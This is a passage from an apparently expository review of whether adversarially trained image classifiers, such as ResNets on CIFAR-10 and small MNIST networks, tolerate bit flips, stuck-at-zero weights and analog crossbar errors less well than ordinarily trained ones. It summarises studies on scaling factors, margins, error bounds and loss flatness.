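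The overall failure rate fell from 0.47 to 0.40 for ResNet-20 and from 0.43 to 0.36 for ResNet-56. Activation faults caused 27% fewer failures in ResNet-20 and 25% fewer in ResNet-56, and Fasfous and colleagues give the 25% figure in their abstract. Failure rates from weight faults rose slightly, from 0.30 to 0.33 and from 0.30 to 0.31. The remedy helped much more when flips were less frequent. Failure rates fell by 23% and 29% with one flip in 200 operations, but by only 2% to 3% with one flip in 10.

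With strong weight decay, the deeper ResNet-56 gained 0.7 points of clean accuracy and 2.0 points of robust accuracy, while ResNet-20 lost 3.9 and 2.5 points. Fasfous and colleagues suggest that ResNet-56 had enough spare weights to benefit from the penalty, whereas ResNet-20 lost weights it needed.

Most of the gap in overall failure rate between adversarial and ordinary training remained. It shrank from 0.18 to 0.11 for ResNet-20 and from 0.21 to 0.14 for ResNet-56. If larger scaling factors in the convolutional layers were the whole cause, the gap should have nearly disappeared once those factors returned to ordinary levels. Fasfous and colleagues attribute the remainder, without having tested this, to the learned parameters of batch normalization, which weight decay did not directly shrink.

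The small increase in weight-fault failures also fits poorly with the simplest version of the explanation, that smaller scaling factors make every flip less harmful. The plotted factors may belong mainly to activations, because weights and activations are quantized separately but the published graphs show only one factor per layer. Alternatively, weight decay may have pushed most weights towards zero while a few large ones kept the range wide, making a typical flip larger relative to a typical weight.

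The increase may also be chance. The published table does not report the variation between training runs, and testing on a large number of images does not measure it. Dangarikar and Merkel, who permanently set weights to zero in a different network, found standard deviations of up to 31 percentage points across five runs at moderate fault rates. The main result is more secure than the small differences because both ResNets showed a large gap in the same direction for both activation and weight faults.

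Multiplying weight decay by 125 also changes what the network learns, so a lower failure rate afterwards is only indirect evidence about scaling factors. A more direct test would be to divide a convolution's weights by seven and adjust the batch normalization after it to compensate. The network would compute the same function with a smaller scaling factor for those weights. If failures depended on the size of a flip, weight faults should then cause fewer of them. By the argument of Stutz and colleagues, they would cause just as many as before.

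### Could lower confidence explain the difference?

Another possible cause is that robust networks have a smaller lead between their top class and the next one. A network gives each class a score, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest. Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, define the margin of a prediction as:

margin = highest logit − second-highest logit

A fault changes the prediction when it pushes this margin below zero. For example, a fault that reduces the top class's lead by 3 changes the prediction if the lead was 2, but not if it was 6. When Yayla and Kumar trained quantized networks with a loss that encourages larger margins, accuracy at a bit error rate of 1% improved by up to 15%.

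Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 of them with ordinarily trained versions of the same architectures. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the robust models generally gave their predicted class a lower probability, whether or not the prediction was right. If the adversarially trained networks of Fasfous and colleagues also had smaller margins, their predictions would have changed more often than those of ordinary networks, even with faults that disturbed the logits of both by the same amount.

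However, lower confidence alone does not prove greater sensitivity to faults. Halving every logit lowers confidence, but it also halves the disturbance that reaches the logits, so the same faults change the same predictions. Sensitivity depends on the margin relative to the disturbance. Grabinski and colleagues did not inject hardware faults.

The robust networks' lower clean accuracy can explain only part of the gap. Misclassified images are often borderline, and their predictions may change easily. As an extreme case, suppose that faults changed the prediction for every image ResNet-20 misclassified. The ordinary network misclassified 8% of images, so its failure rate of 0.29 would imply a rate of about 0.23 on the other 92%. With the same two rates, the adversarially trained network, which misclassified 18.4% of images, would have an overall failure rate of 0.37. Its measured rate was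 0.47, so the extra mistakes account for less than half of the difference. The same calculation for ResNet-56 gives 0.31, compared with a measured 0.43.

Smaller margins on correctly classified images could account for the rest, but the study reports neither margins nor confidence, so it can't rule this out. Comparing the networks on images with similar margins in both would test this explanation. If the robust network still failed more often on those images, faults must disturb its logits more. If the difference disappeared, smaller margins would be the better explanation. Both causes may contribute, since a wider range of activations can enlarge the disturbance while adversarial training reduces the margin.

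### Why the failure rates do not give a FIT estimate

Even the mildest setting produces thousands of flips per image. ResNet-20 performs about 41 million multiplications for each image. If the work is spread evenly over the multipliers, the number of flips is:

flips per image = multiplications × share of multipliers affected × flips per affected operation

| Share of multipliers | Flip rate | Flips per image in ResNet-20 |
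|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 in 500 | about 20,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 500 | about 82,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 10 | about 4.1 million |

These failure rates would be absurdly high as rates in normal use. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* assumes an inference time of 0.3 milliseconds. A chip working continuously at that speed would classify 1.2 × 10¹⁶ images in a billion hours. At the ordinary ResNet-20's failure rate of 0.29, it would have about 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FIT (failures per billion hours), whereas car makers may allow an accelerator less than 1.

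Scaling the results down to one flip is not possible either. If every flip acted independently and had the same probability p of changing the prediction, the failure rate after n flips would be:

failure rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 82,000 flips and a failure rate of 20%, p would be about 2.7 in a million. But thousands of errors in the same image do not act independently. Some cancel out, while others add up to a change that none could cause alone. A single flip might be much less likely than this to change a prediction. The ratio between the two kinds of training could also be different for single flips, so the 62% and 95% increases may not apply to rare faults.

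A FIT estimate starts from the effects of single faults. The Ethos-U55 study injected over two million faults for each network, one per simulated run, and combined the results with the inference time and the measured error rate of the chip's flip-flops. In *FIdelity*, He, Balaprakash and Li modelled single faults on NVDLA, the accelerator design that Fasfous and colleagues also used. They included faults in the circuits that control the calculation, which the multiplier benchmark leaves out, and allowed for one wrong value being reused in several outputs. For an accelerator with unprotected flip-flops, they estimated more than 9.5 FIT, against an automotive requirement of less than 0.2. Neither study compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones, but the same method could measure how much adversarial training changes the failure rate when faults are rare.

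## Do other kinds of fault and other networks show the same effect?

In three studies of other hardware errors, adversarially trained networks again lost more accuracy than the comparison networks. Two of the studies set weights permanently to zero, and the third simulated analog chips, whose arithmetic is never exact. The analog study gives the best evidence because it compares ordinary and adversarial training in four networks. One of the other two studies did not include ordinary training in its fault test, and results in the other varied greatly between runs. None of the three tested a transformer, or faults as rare as those in a normal digital chip.

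### Half or more of the parameters stuck at zero

Duddu and colleagues trained networks with TRADES, which penalises differences between the outputs on clean and altered images. They used CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. To simulate permanent faults, they set randomly chosen parameters to zero. As the share of faulty parameters rose from 50% to 90%, the adversarially trained network lost 26.93% in accuracy and the comparison network lost 1.14%.

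This is the largest difference in any of the studies, but the comparison network was trained with Tikhonov regularization instead of in the ordinary way. In theory, this penalty has the same effect as adding a little random noise to the inputs. Engineers have long used such penalties to make networks tolerate faults, and Duddu and colleagues label this network "fault tolerant". The test therefore compares adversarial training with a method known to help. An ordinary network might have lost 2% or 25% over the same range, and only a loss of 2% would mean that adversarial training does harm.

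The test also measures the loss of accuracy only from a fault rate of 50% upwards, which leaves out any accuracy lost at lower rates. A network already reduced to guessing at a 50% fault rate would show no further loss. The description of the test doesn't name the dataset or mention repeated runs.

### The generalization gap as a substitute for faults

Most of the paper's evidence comes from networks without any faults. Duddu and colleagues use the generalization gap as their main measure of fault tolerance:

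generalization gap = accuracy on training images − accuracy on test images

The reasoning is that a network should both generalize well and keep working after losing a few units if it spreads its computation evenly over many. Earlier research had found that generalization and fault tolerance often improve together. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Tikhonov | TRADES |
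|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 9.3 | 7.0 | 17.2 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 8.6 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 8.0 | 4.9 | 8.9 |

Compared with ordinary training, TRADES nearly doubled the gap on CIFAR-10 but hardly changed it on FashionMNIST. The gap also depended on the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 it was 17.2 with a budget of 8, 11.0 with a budget of 4, and 8.2 with a budget of 2, which is smaller than after ordinary training. If the paper's measure really reflected fault tolerance, mild adversarial training would have improved it.

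There is little reason to trust the gap that far. It depends only on the answers a network gives when its hardware works, and two networks can give identical answers but tolerate faults very differently. For example, going from one copy of a weight to eight averaged copies, as described earlier, leaves every answer and therefore the gap unchanged, but the probability that a bit flip changes the answer falls from 37.5% to zero.

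Duddu and colleagues also compare how widely the parameters are spread, on the theory that a network with a few dominant weights is damaged more by losing one of them. The standard deviation was 0.125 after TRADES and 0.032 after Tikhonov regularization on CIFAR-10, and 0.179 and 0.024 on FashionMNIST. Again, they give no figure for ordinary training, and Tikhonov regularization is likely to narrow the spread because it penalizes large weights. Spread is also a doubtful measure for this kind of fault. Enlarging one layer's weights and shrinking the next layer's to compensate would increase the spread, but setting one of the enlarged weights to zero would do the same damage as before.

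### Stuck-at-zero faults on MNIST

Dangarikar and Merkel tested both an ordinary network and a robust version of it. The network had three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 64 filters, and a final layer of ten units. They trained it on MNIST for ten epochs, and for the robust version they added five epochs on a mixture of clean images and images altered by 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.3. They set a growing share of the weights to zero in software and repeated every test in five independent runs.

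Clean accuracy began to fall at lower fault rates in the adversarially trained network, but the difference between the two networks was small until about 20% faults, after which it became noticeable. Differences at low fault rates may not show up on MNIST, though, because the task is so easy that a network can lose much of its safety margin before it gets any digits wrong.

At higher fault rates, the results vary widely from run to run. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over five runs for the adversarially trained networks with 40% of their weights stuck at zero.

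| Weights pruned beforehand | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.4% ± 31.1 | 60.5% ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 80.9% ± 13.8 | 71.1% ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 93.6% ± 1.4 | 81.1% ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 89.1% ± 7.0 | 79.0% ± 7.4 |
| 80% | 72.4% ± 17.0 | 54.8% ± 17.8 |

The five unpruned networks would have a standard deviation of 31.1 points if, for example, four had kept about 84% accuracy and the fifth had collapsed to about 15%. The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from about 32% to more than 100%, so five runs give only a very rough estimate of the average. Dangarikar and Merkel acknowledge this and ask readers to treat their results as a consistent direction, not as precise measurements.

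Pruning had no consistent effect. At this fault rate, the networks with 40% and 60% of their weights removed did best, and those with none or 80% removed did worst. At a fault rate of 80%, every network's clean accuracy was between 11% and 13%, close to guessing. The good results at moderate pruning may be partly due to training, since the pruned networks were retrained and the unpruned one was not.

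The ordinary network was also trained for only ten epochs, compared with fifteen for the adversarially trained network. A control with five more epochs of ordinary training would have shown whether the longer training or the altered images made the adversarially trained network more fragile. The nominal fault rates are also slightly uncertain. According to the description, each step sets 10% of the remaining active weights to zero, so eight steps would disable 57% of the weights, and reaching 80% would take about fifteen.

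If the difference on MNIST is real, larger scaling factors cannot explain it. The simulation used floating-point weights, which have no scaling factor, and a stuck-at-zero fault changes a weight by the weight's value. The explanation by Fasfous and colleagues for bit flips on their accelerator would then be incomplete at best.

### Networks on analog hardware

Some experimental accelerators multiply with electrical currents instead of digital circuits. Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, simulated such chips. A crossbar is a grid of wires with a small device at each crossing, which stores a weight as an electrical conductance G. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages V. Each device lets through a current of V × G, and the currents add up along each column:

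column current = Σ V × G

One column therefore does many multiplications and additions in a single step, which saves time and energy. But the wires and surrounding circuits have their own resistance, and the devices do not respond in exact proportion to the voltage. In the simulations, the column currents fell short of their ideal values by an average of 14% on a grid of 32 × 32 devices and 26% on one of 64 × 64. The error depends on the voltages and on the weights stored in the grid, so it differs from one image to the next, and rescaling the result by a fixed factor would not remove it.

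Tao and colleagues trained a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, each in a narrow version and a version four times as wide. They trained each of the four networks once in the ordinary way and once with 50-step PGD at each of four budgets (2, 4, 6 and 8). On the smaller crossbar, the ordinary networks lost an average of 3.4 points of clean accuracy and the adversarially trained ones lost 6.2. On the larger crossbar, the losses were 6.4 and 10.3 points. Tao and colleagues describe this in their abstract as a twofold difference, but the averages give ratios of 1.8 and 1.6.

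The table gives individual results for the narrow networks.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy, exact arithmetic | Loss, 32 × 32 crossbar | Loss, 64 × 64 crossbar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 89.9% | 1.6 points | 3.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, budget 2 | 84.6% | 4.1 points | 8.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, budget 6 | 75.2% | 4.3 points | 6.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 67.4% | 5.0 points | 9.5 points |
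| CIFAR-100 | PGD, budget 2 | 59.8% | 7.1 points | 14.3 points |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, budget 6 | 49.0% | 9.8 points | 15.7 points |

Measuring accuracy loss in points usually makes adversarially trained networks look better than they are, but here they still lost more points than ordinary networks. On the larger crossbar, the CIFAR-100 network trained with a budget of 6 lost 32% of its original accuracy, while the ordinary network lost 14%.

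Stronger adversarial training did not always mean greater sensitivity. On CIFAR-10 with the larger crossbar, the network trained with a budget of 2 lost more accuracy than the one trained with a budget of 6. The narrow ResNet-20 trained with a budget of 4 lost the most, 20.1 points, about twice as many as the ordinary version. Tao and colleagues tested the narrow CIFAR-100 networks on only 1,000 images and do not report repeated training runs, so small differences between budgets may be due to chance. The overall difference between the two kinds of training appeared in all four architectures.

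### How large the errors were relative to the signal

The bit-flip experiment of Fasfous and colleagues left open whether errors in a robust network are larger relative to the values around them, or whether everything has simply grown. Tao and colleagues measured the relative size directly. They ran 1,000 images with exact arithmetic and on the larger crossbar, then compared the outputs of each layer:

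noise sensitivity = Σ |exact output − analog output|² / |exact output|²

This figure would not change if an adversarially trained network's values and errors grew in proportion. In the later layers, it was higher in the adversarially trained networks than in the ordinary ones. The corresponding signal-to-noise ratio was lower in layers 8–10 of the narrow ResNet-10 and in nearly all of layers 11–20 of the ResNet-20s. Analog errors are therefore larger relative to the signal in adversarially trained networks, though bit flips may behave differently.

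Tao and colleagues also looked for the cause using measures that don't require simulated hardware. One of them, the layer cushion, compares the strength of a layer's output with the strongest output that its weights and input could in principle produce. A low value means that the layer amplifies its real input little compared with random noise. The cushion was lower after adversarial training in the later layers of both ResNet-10s.

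Another measure, activation contraction, is the ratio of the size of a layer's values before ReLU to their size after it. This ratio was smaller in the adversarially trained ResNet-10s, which means that ReLU removed less. ReLU normally removes many errors, so more of them may survive in these networks. But a ReLU that removes less also lets more of the signal through, which weakens this evidence.

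The measured differences can be small. Between the last two convolutional layers of the narrow ResNet-20, a related cushion averaged 0.1325 after ordinary training and 0.1304 after training with a budget of 4. Noise sensitivity is at most one divided by the square of this cushion, so the limit rises by only about 3%. That pair of layers alone cannot explain a doubling of the accuracy loss, although small differences in many layers could add up.

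### When hardware errors help against attacks

Analog errors cost accuracy on clean images, but they can also spoil an attack. Tao and colleagues attacked the same networks with 50-step PGD. The attacker knew all the weights but assumed that the arithmetic was exact. These are the results for the narrow ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10:

| Training budget | Attack budget | Exact arithmetic | 32 × 32 crossbar | 64 × 64 crossbar |
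|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 69.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 16.2% | 24.1% | 27.8% |
| 6 | 2 | 67.3% | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| 6 | 8 | 37.7% | 41.3% | 42.2% |

Inexact arithmetic raised robust accuracy when the attack budget was larger than the training budget and lowered it otherwise. The arithmetic errors make the network less accurate, but they also mean that the attacker has computed the alteration for a slightly different network. When the attack is strong, this mismatch can prevent more misclassifications than the errors cause. The network already withstands weak attacks, so only the loss of accuracy matters there.

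One exception to the rule is a CIFAR-100 network trained with a budget of 6 and attacked with a budget of 8, which had a robust accuracy of 20.1% with exact arithmetic and 18.2% on the larger crossbar. Random noise also helped less than the crossbars' own errors. When Tao and colleagues added noise with the same mean and spread as those errors to each layer's output, robust accuracy rose by less than 5 points at most, about half the gain from the crossbars.

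The Square attack alters patches of an image by trial and error, without using gradients. With a budget of 4, it cut the accuracy of the ordinary CIFAR-100 network to 3.2% on exact hardware. On the smaller crossbar, the same network classified 44.4% of the same altered images correctly, compared with 36.1% for the network adversarially trained with a budget of 6. Against PGD, however, the ordinary networks had almost no protection on any kind of hardware.

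This protection depends largely on what the attacker knows. Tao and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which attackers with access to the crossbar removed much of the benefit. In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) found that some of the benefit remained on a real IBM chip that stores weights in phase-change memory. Attacks prepared with full access to the chip worked better than those prepared on a model of it, but less well than the same kind of attack on a digital accelerator.

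Digital errors can have a similar effect. In *Efficiency-driven Hardware Optimization for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, Bhattacharjee, Moitra and Panda describe memory that runs at a reduced voltage to save energy. They find that the resulting bit errors weaken adversarial alterations.

These experiments show that faulty hardware can hinder an attacker, but not that adversarial training makes a network tolerate faulty hardware. Lammie and colleagues did not use adversarial training. They also calculated attack success only on images that the network classified correctly, so their measure leaves out the accuracy lost to the hardware itself. On the real chip, that loss was 4.1 points on CIFAR-10.

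### Does any result point the other way?

Lammie and colleagues give a reason to doubt that robustness to altered inputs always conflicts with tolerance to weight errors. Before putting their network on the chip, they retrained it with random noise added to its weights, the usual way to prepare a network for analog hardware. The retrained network was also harder to attack when it ran with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, in line with several earlier studies. Training a network to tolerate weight errors can therefore make it somewhat more robust to altered inputs. This does not imply that adversarial training helps a network tolerate weight errors, since it never exposes the network to them.

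University of Tokyo's *Adversarial training*, a research group's web page, states that adversarially trained models keep a high accuracy when the group injects the variation of analog memory into their weights. This could mean that the models tolerate this variation without being trained on it, which would contradict the results above, or that the group injects it during training so that the models learn to cope with it. The page gives no accuracy figures or comparison with ordinary training, so it isn't strong evidence for either reading.

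The other evidence of no difference comes from the studies already described. TRADES barely changed the generalization gap on FashionMNIST, and the two curves on MNIST stayed close up to about 20% faults. Neither result shows that adversarial training is harmless, because the gap is a poor measure and MNIST is an easy dataset.

### How the fault rates compare

The table sets these studies beside the accelerator experiment of Fasfous and colleagues.

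| Study | Type of fault | Fault rate | Network and data | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fasfous and colleagues | Bit flips in multiplier inputs | 1 in 500 to 1 in 10 operations of affected multipliers | ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training |
| Duddu and colleagues | Parameters stuck at zero | 50% to 90% of parameters | Small network, dataset not named | Tikhonov regularization |
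| Dangarikar and Merkel | Weights stuck at zero | Up to 80% of weights | Three convolutional layers, MNIST | Ordinary training, five epochs fewer |
| Tao and colleagues | Inexact analog arithmetic | Every operation, with an average shortfall of 14% or 26% | ResNet-10, CIFAR-10; ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary training |

The three studies of digital or permanent faults used fault rates far above those a working chip should experience. At 15 FIT per megabit, the rate used in the worked example above, particles flip about one bit in 7.6 billion over a year. Stuck-at faults have other causes and can be much more common, but a chip with 40% of its weights stuck at zero would almost certainly fail its factory test.

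Experiments on memory errors often use much lower rates. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) tested image classifiers with 8-bit weights. In one version, the test error rose from 4.4% without faults to 6.5% when 0.05% of the bits were wrong, and to 40.8% when 0.5% were. These rates correspond to a flipped bit in about 0.4% and 4% of the weights. At 15 FIT per megabit, particles would take almost 4 million years to produce even the lower rate, so it too represents a chip under unusual conditions, such as a very low supply voltage. The experiment did not involve adversarial training, but it shows that bit errors can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy at rates well below the 20% at which the MNIST curves diverged.

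Only Tao and colleagues, in the analog study, did not have to exaggerate the fault rate to see an effect, because arithmetic on a crossbar is normally inexact. Their result is the best evidence that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on hardware in normal use, although it applies only to analog hardware and comes from simulation.

### Transformers

Fault experiments on transformers have found weaknesses that would complicate any comparison between ordinary and adversarial training. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) flipped random bits in the 32-bit floating-point weights of three image classifiers, ViT, DeiT and Swin. Accuracy dropped sharply as the error rate rose, most abruptly for Swin. The drop came mainly from flips in one or a few exponent bits, which set the power of two in a floating-point number. Such a flip can change a weight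 by many orders of magnitude, and could easily hide a difference due to training.

That experiment did not compare ordinary with adversarial training, but this could be done without training new networks from scratch, because adversarially trained Swin models already exist. One is the Swin-L with the highest robust accuracy in the ImageNet table above. Converting the ordinary and adversarially trained models to 8-bit integers before injecting faults would leave no exponent bits to flip.

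It would also take many more than five runs. *Rotated Robustness* reports that random bit flips caused drastic failures in OPT-125M only occasionally, so an experiment with five runs could easily miss them.

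## Why might training against altered inputs make weights more fragile?

Researchers do not yet know why adversarially trained networks tolerate weight errors less well. Their work suggests five explanations: wider ranges of values, reliance on a few weights, a loss that rises steeply as the weights move, small margins between classes, and too little capacity. None of these fits all the experiments above. Theory can explain how a weight error reaches the output, but it does not predict that adversarial training makes the error larger.

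### How a weight error reaches the output

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, calculated how far a network's margins can move when its inputs and weights change at the same time. Their simplest example is a network with four layers in which the weights of layer 2 change, each by at most ε_w. If the input stays the same, the error grows in four steps:

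1. Each unit in layer 2 multiplies the activations z from layer 1 by its weights and adds the products. If every weight is wrong by at most ε_w, the sum is wrong by at most ε_w × ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z.
2. ReLU passes this error on at the same size or smaller.
3. Each unit in layer 3 multiplies the errors by its own weights. In the worst case all the products have the same sign, so the error grows by a factor equal to the sum of the unit's absolute weights. The largest such sum in the layer is ‖W₃‖∞.
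4. The final layer turns the result into a score for each class. The margin between classes a and b depends on the difference between their final weights, w_a − w_b, so the last factor is ‖w_a − w_b‖₁.

Together these give:

change in margin ≤ ε_w × ‖z‖₁ × ‖W₃‖∞ × ‖w_a − w_b‖₁

Each further layer after the faulty one adds another factor of the same kind as ‖W₃‖∞.

If every pixel may also change by up to ε_x, the error in layer 2 is at most:

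ε_w × ‖z‖₁ + ε_x × ‖W₁‖∞ × (‖W₂‖∞ + d × ε_w)

Here d is the number of weights leading into each unit of layer 2. The formula contains the product ε_x × ε_w, so an altered input and a weight error together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

This formula is not specific to adversarial training. The later layers multiply both kinds of error by the same factors, so if adversarial training made those factors smaller, the limit on weight errors would fall too. The limit would rise only if adversarial training enlarged the activations or the later weights.

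### A worked example

Suppose layer 1 produces the activations 1, 0 and 2. Then ‖z‖₁ is 3, and with ε_w = 0.01 each unit in layer 2 is wrong by at most 0.03. Layer 2 has two units, with outputs 1 and 0.8. The final weights are (1, 0) for class a and (−1, 1) for class b. Their difference is (2, −1), which has a 1-norm of 3. The table compares two possible sets of weights for layer 3.

| | Network A | Network B |
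|---|---|---|
| Weights of the two units in layer 3 | (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) | (2, 0.5) and (1.5, 3) |
| Outputs of layer 3 | 0.6 and 0.3 | 2.4 and 3.9 |
| Margin | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Upper bound, errors in layer 2 | 0.03 × 1.5 × 3 = 0.135 | 0.03 × 4.5 × 3 = 0.405 |
| Largest real change, errors in layer 2 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Largest real change, errors in the final layer | 0.018 | 0.126 |

Network B's upper bound is three times network A's, but errors in layer 2 can't move B's margin any further than A's, because in B they partly cancel when the final layer subtracts one output from the other. A higher bound after adversarial training would therefore not prove that the real error had grown.

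The formula in the last row comes from a companion paper, *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021). If only the final layer's weights change, the margin moves by at most 2 × ε_w × ‖z‖₁, where z is now the input to the final layer. After ReLU, lowering every weight of class a by ε_w and raising every weight of class b by ε_w moves the margin by exactly this amount. Network B is seven times as sensitive as network A here because it gets the same margin by subtracting larger numbers. Researchers could calculate this quantity for ordinary and adversarially trained networks without injecting any faults.

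The formulas describe small changes to every weight in a layer, all in the most harmful direction. A bit flip changes only one weight, but may change it a lot. With a scaling factor of 0.01, flipping bit 6 changes a weight by 0.64. If that weight multiplies the activation of 2, the unit is off by 1.28, more than forty times the 0.03 in the example.

### A joint attack on inputs and weights

Tsai and colleagues then tested small MNIST networks, each with about 111,000 weights in dense layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 units. Their attack is a version of PGD that alters images and weights together. In each of 100 steps, it moves every pixel by 0.01 and every weight by 0.0005 in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping the total change to each within a set limit, or budget. They measured accuracy for many combinations of the two budgets and summarised the results as an area under the curve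 (AUC). A larger AUC means better accuracy across the range of budgets.

The networks differed in more than the type of training:

| Training | Input budget | Weight-penalty coefficient β |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0 |
| Weight perturbation | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial | 0.09 | 0 |
| Adversarial with weight penalty, version 1 | 0.08 | 0.0003 |
| Adversarial with weight penalty, version 2 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
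| Joint penalty | 0.3 | 0.02 |

The weight penalty is the part of the theoretical bound that concerns weight errors, added to the training loss. The "weight perturbation" and "joint penalty" networks also had a penalty for input errors, so they used the same kind of loss with different settings.

Tsai and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network was less robust to weight changes than the ordinary one. The network trained for weight perturbation was only slightly more robust to altered inputs than the ordinary one. The last three networks in the table had clearly higher AUC scores than the first three. Of the two networks that combined adversarial training with the weight penalty, the better one scored about 24% higher than the network trained only adversarially, and it also scored higher than the one trained with the joint penalty.

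This is direct evidence that a network can resist altered inputs and still be more fragile to weight changes, but it doesn't show that adversarial training caused the fragility. The ordinary network trained for 300 epochs with the Adam optimizer, a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 50 images, while the adversarially trained networks used other settings. Tsai and colleagues also tuned the budgets and penalties separately for each network.

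The limit on how much the attack can change the weights is fixed, which favours networks with large weights. A change of 0.01 is 10% of a weight of 0.1 but 1% of a weight of 1. In an 8-bit network, the change caused by a bit flip grows with the layer's scaling factor. A network with large weights could therefore do well in this test but badly when bits flip on an accelerator.

### What flatness measures

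The loss of a network is flat if it rises slowly when the weights move, and sharp if it rises quickly. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured it for networks trained against altered images:

average-case flatness = average robust loss after random weight changes − robust loss before them

The robust loss is the loss on images altered by PGD, which attacks the network again after each weight change. A lower value of the flatness measure means a flatter loss. To measure average-case flatness, Stutz, Hein and Schiele made random changes to each layer's weights, with a norm of up to half that of the weights. For worst-case flatness, they searched for the most harmful change within 0.075% of each layer's norm.

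They made the limit relative because rescaling a network's weights can leave its answers unchanged. Doubling the convolutional weights of one network lowered the largest curvature of the loss, a common measure of sharpness, from 1,990 to 505, while halving the original weights raised it to 7,936. A comparison based on curvature alone could therefore rate two equally robust networks very differently.

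The table gives some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is against AutoAttack at the end of training, without early stopping.

| Adversarial training method | Robust accuracy | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 37.2% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| With SiLU in place of ReLU | 40.0% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
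| With weight clipping | 43.5% | 0.41 | 4.57 |
| With adversarial weight perturbation | 45.7% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| With extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Across all the networks, average-case flatness had a correlation of 0.85 with robust loss, so the more robust networks usually had a flatter loss. The correlation was only 0.54 for worst-case flatness. Worst-case flatness also varies between training runs, and retraining the standard network changed it from about 6.5 to 5.1.

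Stutz, Hein and Schiele compared adversarially trained networks with one another and found that those with better resistance to altered inputs also tolerated weight changes better. This need not contradict the fault experiments, because the comparison did not include ordinary networks. A better method of adversarial training could make the loss flatter even if adversarial training as a whole makes it sharper.

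They also measured flatness on altered images, while most of the fault experiments used clean ones. When they measured the flatness of the clean loss instead, its correlation with robust loss was only 0.27. Flatness on altered images is therefore a poor guide to how hardware faults affect a network's predictions on clean images.

### Training against weight changes

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, added a search for harmful weight changes to the min-max objective:

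min over w of [ max over v of the robust loss at w + v ], with ‖v‖ ≤ γ × ‖w‖ in each layer

For each batch, PGD first alters the images. One more gradient step then shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch. Training calculates its update at these shifted weights but applies it to the original ones. With ten-step PGD, this adds about one pass to the usual eleven, which fits the measured overhead of about 8%.

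The method is mainly a remedy for robust overfitting, in which accuracy on altered training images keeps rising while accuracy on altered test images falls. It raised the best robust accuracy that a ResNet-18 reached during training on CIFAR-10 from 52.8% to 55.4% against 20-step PGD. The gain was much larger at the end of training, when robust accuracy was 54.7% with the method and 44.4% without it.

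Wu, Xia and Wang also found that a worst-case weight change limited to 0.5% of each layer's norm raised the loss on altered images far more than random changes up to 200 times as large. Random bit flips fall somewhere between these two cases because they aren't chosen to do harm, but they concentrate a large change in a few weights instead of spreading it over a layer. Wu, Xia and Wang did not inject bit flips, so their results don't show that the method protects against hardware faults.

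A network can also learn to tolerate only a limited amount of weight change. Wu, Xia and Wang obtained the flattest loss at γ = 0.02, the largest value in one of their tests, but robust accuracy was lower on both training and test images. They concluded that very large weight changes make a network hard to train.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, confirmed this limit by varying the size of the weight changes from one eighth of the usual value to eight times it. Small changes improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, but large ones reduced it significantly. In their view, accuracy falls because the network has to use part of its capacity to withstand weight changes and has less left to withstand altered inputs.

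In one study, perturbing the weights helped only for altered images with a low loss, which the network was starting to memorise. For images with a high loss, it reduced robust accuracy. Restricting the weight changes to low-loss images raised the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 55.5% to 58.6%. Part of this gain may be specific to PGD. On a WideResNet, the restriction added 4.3 points against 20-step PGD but only 0.8 against C&W, an attack that uses a different loss.

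### Flatness and bit flips

A flat loss near the trained weights may offer little protection when a fault moves a weight far away. In 32-bit floating-point numbers, flipping the highest exponent bit can turn 0.002 into 6.8 × 10³⁵. Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, tested whether flatness still helps against such flips. They trained a small MNIST network with 21,840 parameters in several ways and flipped bits one at a time. They called a parameter erratic if a single flip could cut accuracy by more than 10% of its original value.

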